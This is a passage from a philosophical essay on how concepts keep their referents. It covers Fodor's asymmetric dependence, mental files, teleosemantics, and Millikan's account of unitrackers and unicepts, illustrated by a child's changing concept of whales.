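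Burge and Putnam also describe their conclusions differently. A review of Burge's essay collection *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that Putnam's slogan is misleading. On Burge's view, the twins' thoughts differ, so there is a difference in their heads, although we have to mention things outside their heads to describe it.

The arthritis example shows more clearly how an individual can be mistaken about a concept's referent than how a community can. If doctors and dictionaries decide what "arthritis" covers, they can't all be wrong about whether it covers the thigh, and if they change their definition they may change the referent. Papineau and Shea (2002), in *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas*, point out that Burge assumes a person's concept gets its content from those around her, or from the experts among them. They say an externalist can narrow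 down the possible referents by relying either on how the world is divided up or on experts. Philip Pettit and John McDowell had argued in 1986 that the first works only for natural kinds. Whales are a natural kind, so a whole community could be wrong about whether they have gills. But an appeal to experts doesn't explain what the experts' own concepts are about.

### Causal laws

Millikan complains that Kripke and Putnam described how words in a public language get their extensions but did not make clear what state of mind a person must be in to understand those words. Jerry Fodor's theory is about mental symbols and applies to creatures with no language to inherit. He also wanted to explain what a symbol means without mentioning meanings, beliefs or intentions, so he could not use a speaker's intention to keep a word's reference, as Kripke did.

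The simplest causal theory is that a mental symbol refers to whatever reliably causes it to occur in someone's thinking. But if cows seen on dark nights reliably make a person think "horse", the theory implies that the symbol refers to both horses and cows-on-dark-nights, so the person has not made a mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a symbol that both dogs and blows to the head can cause. The theory has to explain why the symbol means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head".

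Fodor's solution, in its developed form, is a set of conditions that together are enough for a symbol to mean something. For the symbol "horse" to mean horse, they are:

1. It is a law that horses cause "horse" thoughts.
2. Horses have actually caused some "horse" thoughts.
3. If anything other than horses causes "horse" thoughts, it does so only because horses do, whereas horses would still cause them even if that other thing did not.

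The relation in the third condition is asymmetric dependence. On dark nights, cows make people think "horse" because they look like horses. If horses couldn't cause "horse" thoughts, cows couldn't either. But if people got better at telling the two apart at night, cows would stop causing "horse" thoughts and horses would still cause them. The dependence has to hold at the time in question, regardless of the order in which someone learned things. Pictures gave Joan her first "whale" thoughts, but her concept isn't about pictures if they would stop causing those thoughts without the connection with whales.

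These conditions don't require Joan to have true beliefs about whales. *Reference and Naturalism* points out that, on Fodor's theory, no meaning depends on any other meaning, because each symbol has its own causal connection with the world. Joan can therefore change her mind about gills, fish and blood without changing what "whale" means. This is how Fodor avoids the holism that he and Lepore criticised.

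One difficulty is that people generally need some information about a thing to respond to it. Whales could hardly cause "whale" thoughts in a person who had no idea what they looked like and had nobody to ask. Eric Margolis answers in "How to Acquire a Concept" (1998) that beliefs about a thing are part of a sustaining mechanism. They keep the causal link working, but the link gives the concept its content. He says the mechanism can be a theory that connects a physicist with protons, a set of typical outward features that connects a child with an animal, or deference, which connects someone with a thing that only other people can identify. At six, Joan might rely on adults and picture books. At twelve she might look for a blowhole, and if she becomes a marine biologist she may use genetic tests. Each time, she would replace one mechanism with another but keep the same link to whales.

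It is less clear that the link was to whales in the first place. A whale shark would also have made Joan think "whale" when she was six. If she was responding to anything enormous in the sea, both animals caused the thought in the same way and neither connection depended on the other, so the third condition would fail for whales. It could be satisfied if she was relying on adults, since a whale shark would have made her think "whale" only because she took it for one of the animals adults called whales. So her beliefs and habits of deference seem to help determine which dependence holds, even if they are not part of what the concept means.

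Many critics suspect that Fodor has the explanation backwards. He holds that a symbol means horse because other things, such as cows, cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do. But perhaps this dependence exists because the symbol already means horse, and cows cause "horse" thoughts when people mistake them for horses. Fodor can answer that the laws and their dependence are facts about causes, which we can state without mentioning meaning, but he still has to explain why the dependence runs in the right direction. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that, contrary to Fodor's view, we can't restrict the discussion to imagined cases in which his conditions hold. In the case of Joan at six, whether they hold is the point in doubt.

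Only the second condition concerns history. It prevents XYZ from being the referent of "water" on Earth, because XYZ has never caused anybody here to think of water. But unicorns have never caused a thought either, so the conditions can't explain how a simple symbol could mean unicorn.

### Files and channels of information

Treating concepts as files explains their connection with the world more simply. John Perry used the idea in "A Problem about Continued Belief" (1980) to explain how a person can keep a belief about something as her situation changes, and François Recanati developed it at length in *Mental Files* (2012). For both, a file refers to the thing the thinker is getting information from, through perception, memory or what other people tell her, even if something else fits the file's entries better.

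Suppose that Joan, on a beach, sees a dark shape far out at sea. She opens a mental file on it and records that it is a whale, alive and about to dive. The shape is actually an upturned boat. Every entry is false, and some whale may fit them all. The file is still about the boat, because the light reaching her eyes comes from the boat. When she finds out what the shape is, she can correct all the entries and keep the file.

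Recanati distinguishes types of mental file by the relation they depend on. A file that depends on seeing something lasts only while the person can see it. When she looks away, a file based on memory can take over the information. Other files accept information from any source, as Joan's file on whales does. Recanati holds that the relation fixes a file's referent, and the stored information guides what the person thinks and does about that referent. His theory therefore describes the thinker's state of mind more fully than Kripke's or Putnam's does. It also accounts for Millikan's Bing and Bang, whose matching memories come from different men.

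A channel of information, however, passes through many things on its way to the thinker. Joan's information about whales reaches her through an author, a printer and a book, and her file isn't about any of those. Channels can also mix. If she copies a fact from an aquarium sign about whale sharks into her file on whales, some of the file's information comes from whale sharks. We would say that she has put the fact in the wrong file, which is possible only if the file was already about whales and not about everything that has contributed to it. Recanati explains this by saying that a file has the function of storing information gained through a particular relation to its object. He then needs to explain how a file gets that function.

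## Teleosemantics: how a function can fix what a state is about

Joan can put a fact about whale sharks in the wrong file only if the file is supposed to be for whales. Teleosemantic theories explain what the file is supposed to be for by its function, using a notion of function taken from biology.

### Proper functions

Ruth Millikan introduced the term "proper function" in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough version of the definition. For a thing to have an effect F as its proper function, at least one of two conditions must hold:

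1. The thing is a copy of earlier things (or a copy of a copy), and it exists partly because they did F.
2. Some other device produced the thing. That device had the function of bringing about F in the circumstances, and it normally does so by producing things of this sort.

Hearts meet the first condition. Our ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped our ancestors survive and have children with hearts. Their hearts also made a thumping noise, but the noise doesn't help explain why there are hearts today, so making it is not a function of the heart. Millikan needs the second condition for learned concepts.

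A heart can be too diseased to pump and still have the function of pumping. Garson and Papineau explain in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* that a trait's function depends on its history, while its ability to perform that function depends on its present structure. Robert Cummins had instead defined a part's function as whatever it contributes to the workings of a larger system. On his account, clouds have the function of making rain in the water cycle, but a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping. Millikan accepts that scientists often use "function" this way, but thinks this use leaves out what a thing is for. She also denies that we count broken can openers as can openers because they resemble working ones. A can opener built on an entirely new principle would still be a can opener, even if it never opened a can.

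A thought that has a function can fail to perform it, so functions allow for the errors that the simplest causal theory of reference ruled out. A thought can fail even when nothing is broken. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, contrasts a broken coffee machine with a working one that has no coffee in it. Millikan thinks failures of thought are usually like the empty machine, according to Bar-On's *Ruth Millikan/Beyond Concepts*, a set of reading notes that Millikan edited. There was probably nothing wrong with Joan's brain when she was six. She had a picture book and had never had the chance to compare a whale with a whale shark.

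### What a bee's dance represents

A honeybee that has found nectar flies home and dances. The form of the dance varies with the direction and distance of the nectar, and bees that watch the dance then fly to the nectar. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in their *Introduction* to *Millikan and Her Critics*, use this example to explain how Millikan derives contents from functions.

Millikan starts with two cooperating mechanisms. A producer in the dancing bee makes the dance, and a consumer in each watching bee turns it into a direction of flight. The consumer's function is to get the bee to nectar, because the same mechanism in earlier bees did this, which helped their colonies survive.

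We then have to explain how the consumer managed this on the occasions that account for its survival. Flying southeast after a certain dance gets a bee to nectar only if there is nectar to the southeast. Millikan calls the presence of nectar there a Normal condition, meaning one we have to mention to explain how a mechanism performed its function in the past. Normal conditions are not average ones. Millikan points out that if we threw every mouse except one into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, but a vacuum would not become a Normal condition for the remaining mouse's behaviour.

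Bees also need oxygen to fly, so oxygen is another Normal condition, but the dance does not represent oxygen. Millikan excludes it with a mapping rule, which is a systematic correspondence between possible dances and possible states of the world. If the dance changes, the location of the nectar has to change in a corresponding way for the bees to find it, but nothing about the oxygen has to change. Because the rule covers all possible dances, it also gives content to a dance that no bee has performed before.

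So a dance represents the condition that had to hold for the watching bees' response to succeed in the way that explains why the response survived. If someone moves the nectar, the bees still fly southeast and find nothing. The dance was false, which is possible because its content did not depend on where the nectar was this time.

The content also doesn't depend on what usually causes the signal. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and they look up when they hear the eagle call. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, supposes for the sake of argument that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the eagle calls. The call would still mean that there was an eagle, because looking up only helps when there is one. Evolution could favour such a system because missing an eagle may be fatal, while a false alarm only wastes a glance. If Papineau is right, Joan's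 concept could be about whales even if most of the animals that made her think "whale" were not whales.

In Joan's case, the producer and consumer would both be in her head. Her senses and memory would produce representations, and the systems that guide her reasoning and actions would consume them. Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that brains always divide neatly into producers and consumers, because some research on how rats find their way suggests that they have an internal map with no separate map-reader. Millikan replies that producers and consumers can share parts and that nothing in the brain has to "read" a representation.

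Michael Rescorla makes a more basic objection, that scientists can explain what bees do without supposing that dances are true or false, whereas psychologists can't explain what people do without supposing that beliefs are. As Ryder and colleagues report, Millikan answers that her account explains how the bees' behaviour fits or fails to fit their surroundings, and that her critics never specify what else truth helps to explain in psychology. If Rescorla is right, the theory could still be true of people, but its success with bees would be weaker evidence that it works for beliefs.

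### Functions for things no ancestor met

If content comes from evolved functions, it is hard to see how anyone could have a concept of something that played no part in evolution. Bees have been dancing about nectar for a very long time, but Joan's ancestors may never have seen a whale, and they certainly never saw a microwave oven, one of Justin Garson's examples in a 2019 book.

Millikan's answer begins with the chameleon, whose colour-changing mechanism she supposes evolved for camouflage. The mechanism has the relational function of making the skin match whatever the chameleon is sitting on. When the animal is on a brown branch, the mechanism has the function of making its skin brown. Millikan calls this an adapted function, because it comes from combining the relational function with the branch. The brown skin has the derived function of hiding the chameleon, even if no chameleon has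 ever been that shade of brown before.

| | Relational function of the mechanism | What it has to match or fit this time | Adapted function of the mechanism | Derived function of what it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | make the skin match the background | a brown branch | make the skin brown | hide the chameleon |
| Bee | make a dance that corresponds to the location of nectar | nectar to the southeast | make this particular dance | send other bees southeast |
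| Duckling | make a tracker for the duckling's mother | Samantha | make a tracker for Samantha | track Samantha |

The duckling is the example closest to a learned concept. Ducklings imprint soon after hatching, becoming attached to a moving thing and following it around. On Millikan's account, imprinting has the relational function of setting up a tracker for the duckling's mother, whoever she is. If a duckling's mother is Samantha, its tracker has the function of tracking Samantha. No earlier duckling's survival depended on following Samantha, but many survived because they followed their own mothers.

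The tracker gets this function from what imprinting did for earlier ducklings and from the fact that Samantha is this duckling's mother, not from any belief about Samantha. The duckling doesn't have to know either of these things or have any concept of a mother. It may at first recognise Samantha by a single feature and later rely on her voice instead, but the facts that gave the tracker its function stay the same. If the duckling follows the wrong duck one day, the tracker has failed to track Samantha, but tracking her is still its function.

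The description "the duckling's mother" belongs to our account of imprinting and isn't stored in the duckling, which answers the descriptivist objection that Samantha is the referent because she fits it. Causal descriptivism requires Joan to believe something about where her word came from, whereas Millikan's account only requires the duckling to have a mechanism with the right history.

The case is less clear when imprinting goes wrong. Imprinting makes the duckling follow the first moving thing it sees, so the tracker has the function of tracking that thing as well as the mother. Usually they are the same. If the first moving thing is a farmer's dog, the two functions have different targets, and Bar-On notes that on Millikan's view the duckling's representation may be equivocal from the start. Function therefore gives a single referent only when the mechanism's usual shortcut picks out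 the thing it evolved to find.

People would need something much more flexible than imprinting. Roloff thinks it plausible that we have mechanisms with the relational function of producing a concept of whatever we have just encountered. When someone first hears about democracy, such a mechanism would produce a concept with the derived function of collecting and storing information about democracies. Joan's concept of whales could have got its function this way, and her belief about gills would then have been a mistake about whales.

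This would explain how a concept can be about something new, but not why Joan's was about whales. A duckling has only one mother, but when Joan opened her picture book, she came across a page, a picture, a word and, less directly, an animal. The animal was a whale, a mammal and a large sea creature. "Whatever she has just come across" could be any of these. Millikan's fuller account of how human concepts get their targets includes a role for words and for mechanisms that test whether a person's judgements are consistent. In *Beyond Concepts* (2017), she calls the tracker a unitracker and the link that joins the stored information a unicept. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her view that a unicept's referent corresponds to what its unitracker "is designed to track".

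Critics have also questioned whether derived functions are legitimate. Garson complained that Millikan first denies functions to things that don't reproduce, then uses a separate notion to give them functions. He also argued that her solution is limited in the same way as the bee dance, which can vary the direction and distance it signals but can't signal anything about communism. Roloff replies that this limit comes from the bees' simple system, not from derived functions in general. He adds that adapted and derived functions are only descriptions of what a relational function amounts to in a particular situation. This seems right, because anyone who accepts that chameleons have a mechanism for matching their background should also accept that, on a brown branch, the mechanism is supposed to turn them brown.

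### Can learning create functions by itself?

Some teleosemanticists think that learning can give mental states functions more directly, because learning is itself a kind of selection. Garson and Papineau imagine a rat in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. Eating red things brings a reward, so the brain keeps the connection from the red-sensitive neuron and loses the other. They conclude that the surviving connection now has the function of making the rat eat, because it survived by doing that, and that it needn't have produced copies of itself to have this function.

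Justine Kingsbury, in *Learning and Selection* (2008), argues that selection requires copying. Waves wear down soft rocks on a beach faster than hard ones, but nobody thinks the hardness of the surviving rocks has a function. Garson and Papineau answer that connections in a brain compete with one another, whereas one rock's hardness doesn't affect how fast the next one wears away.

Even if Garson and Papineau are right about the rat, much human learning does not work this way. Kingsbury describes reading that Paris is the capital of France and simply coming to believe it, without trying out other beliefs about the capital and dropping the ones that failed. Joan learned most of what she knows about whales this way, so on Kingsbury's argument those beliefs would need functions derived from the mechanisms that formed them, as Millikan proposed. Garson and Papineau accept derived functions in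 some cases, such as when a dog learns that a bell means food.

Nicotine releases dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards, and so strengthens drug-seeking behaviour without the rewards that normally cause the release. Garson and Papineau argue that the strengthened connections do not get their functions from the normal operation of the learning system. Roloff replies that Millikan only requires a process close to the normal one. Millikan has to allow this, because beliefs formed in a completely Normal way would all be true, and she wants false beliefs to have functions too. But she does not say how close the process must be, so it is unclear how badly Joan's early learning could have gone and still produced a concept of whales.

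### The frog and the fly

Teleosemanticists also disagree about how functions determine content, and their usual test case is a frog catching a fly. When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, certain fibres in its optic nerve become active and the frog snaps at it. Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues called these fibres "bug-perceivers" in the 1950s. Frogs also snap at small pellets that an experimenter moves past them. The frog has made a mistake about the pellet if the activity represents food, but not if it represents something small, dark and moving.

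Millikan determines what a state represents by looking at its consumer, the system that uses it. Snapping helped earlier frogs survive only when it got them food, so the activity represents food and is in error when a pellet causes it. Papineau reaches the same result with a general formula. If a representation R leads to behaviour B, and the purpose of the system using R is to achieve an end E, then R represents the condition under which B will bring about E. For the frog, E is getting food into its stomach, and the condition is that something edible is in front of it.

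Papineau applies the formula to creatures with desires by giving each desire its own end. The heart's specific function is to pump, and it performs that function even if the body gets no oxygen because the lungs have failed. Similarly, a desire for water has fulfilled its function once the water is in the body, even if the person is too ill to benefit. Beliefs then represent the conditions under which acting on them would satisfy desires. Satisfying a desire by luck doesn't make the belief true. If a monkey heads for a dry stream, believing it contains water, and finds a pool on the way, its thirst is satisfied, but the belief was false and did not perform its own function.

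This seems to give Joan's concept a stable referent. If she wants to see a whale and believes that there is one in the next tank, her belief is true if going there will get her what she wants. Learning about gills may send her to a different tank, but she would still want to see a whale. But her desire involves her concept of whales, and at six she might have been happy with a whale shark. Evolution can't settle whether she wanted to see whales or enormous fish as directly as it can settle what thirst is for. If what she wants depends on what her concept refers to, it is circular to explain what the concept refers to by what she wants.

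Karen Neander puts more weight on the system that produces a sensory state. In her view, the state represents what that system has the function of responding to. Garson and Papineau's rat would represent the red things as red, and the frog would represent something small, dark and moving. When the frog snaps at a pellet, its visual system has done what it should. Neander thinks these contents are more useful in neuroscience, where researchers study what a visual system detects. Garson and Papineau object that the frog's visual system also evolved to respond to patterns on the retina, so Neander needs a further rule to explain why it represents the object outside rather than the pattern.

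Millikan argues that a representation can also be true by accident. Someone might infer from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and he might happen to be there. Her belief is as useful to her as if she had good evidence. Millikan concludes that evolution favoured producing true representations rather than producing them in one particular way. Her emphasis on the consumer also has awkward results. Paul Pietroski imagined a creature whose response to the light of dawn helps it avoid predators. On Millikan's theory, its inner state means something like "no predators this way", even if the creature can't detect predators. Millikan replies that we often represent things we can't detect, as when we have beliefs about the future, and that Pietroski wrongly credits the whole creature with a content that belongs to one of its parts.

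Neander's proposal is about sensory states, so it doesn't directly apply to Joan's concept of whales. If we extended it to her concept, the referent would depend largely on how we described what she had learned to respond to. We might say that she was responding to enormous animals with gills at six, and to animals with blowholes at twelve. The referent could then change when she learned a new way of recognising whales, as it does for a descriptivist.

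In Fred Dretske's theory, learning helps fix what a state is about rather than threatening it. He started from indication: one thing indicates another if, given certain background conditions, the first never occurs without the second. A state represents what it has the function of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why he thought this wasn't enough to settle what a state represents. Some sea bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We could say that their magnets misrepresented where the safe mud was, or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic north, and nothing in the bacteria's history decides between these descriptions.

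In 1986, Dretske proposed that a state has a definite content only if the animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. If an animal has one fixed detector, its state might represent the thing or merely the sign the detector relies on. An animal that can always add new signs has no fixed list of signs for its state to be about. A frog with a hard-wired fly detector would fail this requirement, so there would be no definite answer about the pellet. Joan would meet it because she can recognise whales from pictures, from their blowholes and from what people tell her, and these have only whales in common. On this view, changes in her information help make the referent definite.

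Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so there is a complete list of signs after all. Another difficulty is that if Joan's "whale" thoughts sometimes occurred when she saw a whale shark while she was learning, they didn't strictly indicate whales then, and so couldn't have acquired the function of indicating them. Dretske sometimes seemed to have a looser notion of indication in mind, but he did not develop it. By 1988 he had stopped requiring learning for content in general, though he still required it for the kind of content that explains behaviour. Millikan denies that anything has the function of carrying information. As *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains, she thinks a sign's function must be one of its effects, whereas whether it carries information depends on how it came about.

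Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines information with functions differently. It starts from task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces reliably in a range of circumstances and that a process such as evolution or learning has stabilised because of their consequences. A state represents a condition if it carries information about that condition and this information explains how the system performs its task. The frog's task is to catch food. Activity in its optic nerve correlates with both small dark moving things and food, but the correlation with food explains more directly how snapping kept frogs alive. On Shea's account, the activity therefore seems to represent food, although the account may not settle whether it represents food or flies.

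Shea and Millikan also disagree about the bees. Shea thinks watching bees rely on the correlation between each dance and the location of nectar, so an arbitrary code, in which similar dances did not stand for similar distances, would have served them just as well. Millikan replies that an accidentally correct dance helps the watchers as much as any other, so correlational information can't explain how they succeed.

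On Shea's account, Joan's brain can acquire new functions during her life, because learning can stabilise a task. What her "whale" state represented at six would depend on which information explained her successes at the time. If she had only pleased her parents by naming pictures, the relevant information might have been about the pictures, the animals in them or the words her parents used. Later learning could replace her ways of recognising whales without changing the referent, as long as information about whales still explained her successes. If she moved next to an aquarium that held only whale sharks, and learned to use the same state to find her way to them, its referent could change.

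## Millikan on concepts: tracking a thing and storing information about it

A duckling needs to track only its mother, but Joan can learn to track whales, gold, her uncle and thousands of other things. Millikan explains how by asking what concepts are for. She set out her answer in a 1998 article, published with replies from many psychologists and philosophers. She expanded it in *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000) and restated it in new terms in *Beyond Concepts* (2017).

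### Substances

The account covers only concepts of what Millikan calls substances. A substance is anything about which you can learn something on one occasion that will hold on others, provided there is a reason why it holds. Millikan takes the word from Aristotle and uses it for individuals such as a child's mother, stuffs such as milk, and kinds such as cats. If you see one cat eat fish, you can expect other cats to eat fish. If your friend Xavier knows Greek today, he will probably still know it next week. Some of what you learn doesn't carry over, such as that a cat is black or that Xavier is awake. Opaque liquids are not a substance, because there is nothing to learn about them as a group beyond what you could learn separately about opaque things and about liquids.

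Things stay alike for very different reasons. Samples of a chemical element behave alike because of their inner structure. Chairs are alike partly because they have to fit human bodies and people copy old designs. Members of an animal species inherit copies of the same genes. Xavier is much the same today as yesterday because physical processes preserved most of his features overnight. Papineau and Shea add the example of printed copies of Magna Carta, which all descend from one original and which proofreaders help to keep alike.

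A person doesn't have to know any of these reasons. Joan could learn about whales at six because whales really are alike in many ways. Millikan accepts that some substances are better than others, since they allow more predictions or more reliable ones, and that many have vague boundaries. But she thinks the boundaries, however rough, exist in the world and people discover them.

### Recognising the same thing again

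Suppose you are hungry, and you know that there is yogurt in the fridge and that yogurt is good to eat. These facts will help you only if you grasp that they are about the same stuff. In Millikan's caricature, someone who stored one fact under a mental heart symbol and the other under a mental diamond would stay hungry.

People need to store facts about things because they can't observe all of a thing's properties at once. We can't tell that sugar is sweet until it is in our mouths, or that Xavier knows Greek while he is speaking another language. This also makes things harder to recognise, because the property that would help us is often hidden. So Millikan thinks we need as many ways of recognising a thing as we can get. You may know your sister by her face, her footsteps or her handwriting. You can also use what you know about her. If she doesn't know any French, the woman you hear speaking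 it must be someone else. All of these methods sometimes fail, but we would hardly ever recognise anybody if we relied only on infallible ones.

None of these methods defines who your sister is, and Millikan thinks our methods for recognising kinds and stuffs don't define them either. Psychologists have usually treated recognising a cat as classification, in which a person checks an animal against the requirements for being a cat. Millikan compares classification to the work of a librarian, who can examine a whole book before deciding where to shelve it. Someone who recognises a cat usually has much less to go on, and wants to use what she already knows about cats to predict what she hasn't observed about this one.

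The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that individuals and kinds are too different for Millikan to treat concepts of them alike. If your mother has just driven away, the woman in the bathroom isn't your mother, but there can be one mouse in the car and another in the bathroom. Millikan replied that both sorts of concept have the same job of keeping track of something and carrying what one has learned about it from one encounter to the next. She had never denied that children know the difference between individuals and kinds.

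### Concept and conception

Millikan thinks that talk of having "the same concept" is ambiguous in the same way as talk of having "the same ability". Suppose you tie your shoelaces by making one loop and winding the other lace around it, while I make two loops and knot them together. We have the same ability if we count abilities by their results, but different abilities if we count them by their methods. Similarly, a child and an organic chemist can both recognise sugar and learn about it, but the chemist has far more reliable methods and knows to ask more sophisticated questions. In Millikan's terms, the two have the same concept of sugar but different conceptions of it.

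Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, is a more extreme case. She got most of her information through touch and vibration, yet she used a large English vocabulary in the normal way. Millikan notes that Keller mentioned clouds, the sound of a trumpet and the colour red. Her conceptions of many things must have differed greatly from those of people who could see and hear, but it would be strange to conclude that she was writing about different things. Joan's conceptions of whales at six and twelve also have little in common.

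Descriptivists can accept much of this, because different descriptions can fit the same thing, as Russell noted about Bismarck. Cases in which a person's conception fits something else better are harder for them.

### Why an ability is not a disposition

The three-year-old who took her clean-shaven father for her Uncle Albert was disposed to call both men by that name, although her concept was of her uncle alone. Millikan distinguishes such a disposition from an ability by comparing her to a child learning to ride a bicycle. When the child wobbles and falls off, we say that she has partly learned to ride, not that she has fully mastered a different skill of wobbling and falling off. People can also fail at something they have already learned, as when someone who can walk trips.

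The linguist George Lakoff wrote that two-year-olds often call lions and tigers "kitty", and concluded that their categories differ from those of adults. Millikan asks how he knows the children don't think lions are kitties that have grown very big. If they do, they will later learn how to recognise cats, and the meaning of "kitty" will stay the same.

We still have to explain what makes something an ability to recognise cats rather than cats, lions and tigers. Papineau and Shea explain that, for Millikan, an ability has a purpose that depends on its history. If people have a mechanism because it recognised some substance in the past, it is an ability to recognise that substance, even if it can't do so now. A learned ability gets its purpose from the mechanism that produced it, through the derived functions described earlier. Suppose people have an evolved mechanism for learning faces. When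 you learn a new person's face, the resulting ability has the purpose of recognising that person, even though your ancestors never met them.

The person doesn't have to intend this purpose. Millikan points out that nobody thinks the function of vision depends on the intentions of people with eyes. She also argues that if we called everything a frog snaps up its "prey", including pellets, we would need another word for what the snapping is for. She thinks it would be equally unhelpful to use "extension" for whatever a person happens to apply a concept to.

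A descriptivist might say that it is simpler for a concept to refer to whatever has the properties the person has in mind. Millikan replies that people also make mistakes about properties, so descriptivists have to explain what makes a thought about one property and not another. They might say that it is about the property we recognise correctly in normal conditions. But normal conditions for seeing the shape of a mountain are very different from those for seeing the shape of a flea. Millikan says that anyone who can define them without circularity has given her what she needs to define normal conditions for recognising whales. This is a good reply to anyone who finds her account more mysterious than descriptivism, but a descriptivist could accept her theory for thoughts about properties and still think that a description fixes the referent of "whale".

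Colin Allen, a philosopher who studies animal minds, asked what evidence could show that someone's concept had kept its referent. Infant vervet monkeys give the eagle call when they see all sorts of things in the air, including falling leaves. As they get older, they restrict it to the birds of prey that hunt vervets. They might be getting better at recognising eagles, or the meaning of the call might be changing. Similarly, the psychologist Fei Xu and two colleagues couldn't see how to tell what a person was tracking except by what she mostly succeeded in recognising.

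Millikan answered that facts about the past determine what a concept is about, just as they determine whether someone is really remembering something. If vervets evolved to develop calls for particular predators, an infant's call is an immature signal for those predators. This seems right for vervets, but Joan did not inherit a concept of whales, so the relevant history must include her own learning, which is usually much harder to reconstruct.

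### The argument for a stable referent

Millikan's reasons for thinking that a concept can keep its referent fit together as follows:

1. A concept of a substance is an ability to recognise that substance on different occasions and to store and use information about it.
2. The purpose of an ability depends on how the person came to have it. It doesn't depend on how well, or by what methods, she exercises it now.
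3. A concept refers to the substance that the ability has the purpose of recognising.
4. A person's conception of a substance consists of her ways of recognising it and her beliefs and expectations about it.
5. She can change all of these without changing how she came to have the ability.
6. So she can change any part of her conception, and eventually all of it, and still have a concept of the same substance.

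Millikan holds that conceptions play no part in fixing the extension, which is a stronger conclusion than most externalists need. Papineau and Shea point out that a more moderate externalist could say that people's conception of water narrows down what "water" might refer to, and that outside facts then determine whether it refers to H₂O or XYZ.

Descriptivists would reject the third step. But even someone who accepts it should be careful about the fifth, because a person's conception affects what she goes on to do. Suppose Joan's belief about gills had led her to spend much of her childhood in front of a tank of whale sharks, learning about what she saw. Her early conception would have helped to determine the history that gave her concept its purpose. Millikan can say that the conception was only a cause of that history, and that the history fixes the referent whether or not the conception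 fits it. So the argument shows that new information doesn't change the referent just by fitting something else better. The referent might still change if the new information leads a person to track something else.

### Unitrackers and unicepts

Imagine Joan is on a boat. She sees a spout of water, hears the guide say there is a whale ahead, and remembers reading that whales suckle their young. Her unitracker for whales lets her treat all of this as information about the same kind of animal, and her unicept links the pieces once she has stored them. Millikan compares a unicept to a nest of leads that can activate one another. Thinking about whales might remind Joan of their size one time and their breathing another, although she would be using the same unicept.

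The contents of the nest don't determine what it is about. So Millikan says Bing's unicept is of Tweedledee and Bang's is of Tweedledum, although Bing and Bang remember exactly the same things. If Bing later meets Tweedledum, mistakes him for Tweedledee and stores what he learns with his earlier memories, his unicept will link information from two men. Millikan calls such a unicept equivocal. The table shows this and two other ways a unicept can fail, with her examples and versions of them for Joan.

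| Failure | What has gone wrong | Millikan's example | How it might happen to Joan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocal | One unicept links information about several things | "Weight", before scientists distinguished weight from mass | She stores what she learns about whales and whale sharks together |
| Redundant | Several unicepts link information about one thing | The evening star and the morning star, which are both Venus | She thinks that orcas and killer whales are different animals |
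| Empty | There is nothing for the unicept to be about | Santa Claus | She believes a story about a sea serpent |

A false belief is different from all three of these failures. Joan can believe that whales have gills and still have a unicept that is about whales and nothing else. But it isn't always clear whether someone has made a simple mistake or has an equivocal unicept, and Millikan describes the referent in two ways that can pick out different things. In 2017 she wrote that it is what the unitracker is designed to track, and in 2025 that it is whatever the unicept has been collecting information about. If Joan adds a fact to her whale unicept from a sign about whale sharks, the earlier description implies that she has made a mistake about whales. On a literal reading of the later one, her unicept is now partly about whale sharks. Millikan presumably doesn't want every mistaken identification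 to make a unicept equivocal. In 1998 she called a concept equivocal when it was unclear which substance was "primarily responsible" for the information in it or for the way the person had learned to recognise things.

Millikan also complicated her treatment of the word "kitty" in her reply to the commentators. She said that a child who stores information about zoo tigers with what adults tell her about kitties has a concept that is equivocal between house cats and cats in general. So the child may not simply be mistaken about tigers. Joan's concept at six could also have been equivocal, if she had already learned a lot from whale sharks that she took for whales. If she had only a picture book about whales, her concept was probably about whales alone.

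When a concept badly mixes different things, Millikan thinks it is useless to insist on knowing what it really refers to, just as biologists don't need to decide how deformed a heart can be before it stops being a heart. She thinks much of the history of science consists of separating things that people had confused, such as weight and mass, or oxygen and other oxidising substances. If she is right, there may sometimes be no definite answer to whether a person is still thinking about the same thing, because they weren't thinking about a single thing before.

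Millikan has also changed how she describes concepts. In 2000 she called a concept an ability, which a child and a chemist could share. In 2017 she denied that there are any empirical concepts and replaced them with unicepts. Each unicept belongs to one person, so two people can no more share one than they can share a heart. In defense of this change, she pointed out that children learn about 40,000 words in their first fourteen years. She found it incredible that adults could pass on a definition of each word without stating it, when philosophers can't agree on what "knowledge" means.

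In his commentary, Shea suggested that Millikan had shown that a common view of concepts is wrong, not that concepts don't exist. He added that, on her own theory, her information about unicepts and other people's information about concepts probably refer to the same thing. Millikan replied that she did not wish to replace concepts with unicepts and that people surely share many concepts, but she left open whether Bing and Bang share one. Shea's reading seems better, because her argument about the 40,000 words counts only against theories on which concepts have shared definitions. Her explanation of how Joan's thoughts can stay about whales is the same whether we say "concept" or "unicept".

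### Learning about things through words

Joan had never seen a whale when she opened her picture book. Many adults can think about Aristotle or molybdenum although they couldn't recognise either. This looks like a problem for a theory on which having a concept of something means being able to recognise it.

Millikan answers that hearing about a thing is another way of perceiving it. Rain makes one sound on a roof and another on the ground, and when it falls on English speakers it can sound like "Hey, guys, it's raining!" She also compares language to television, on which people see a newsreader frown although they are looking at a pattern of light on a screen. Millikan cites experiments suggesting that we believe what we hear or read unless we make an effort not to. People were more likely to believe what they were told when they had to do something else at the same time, such as counting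 backwards in threes.

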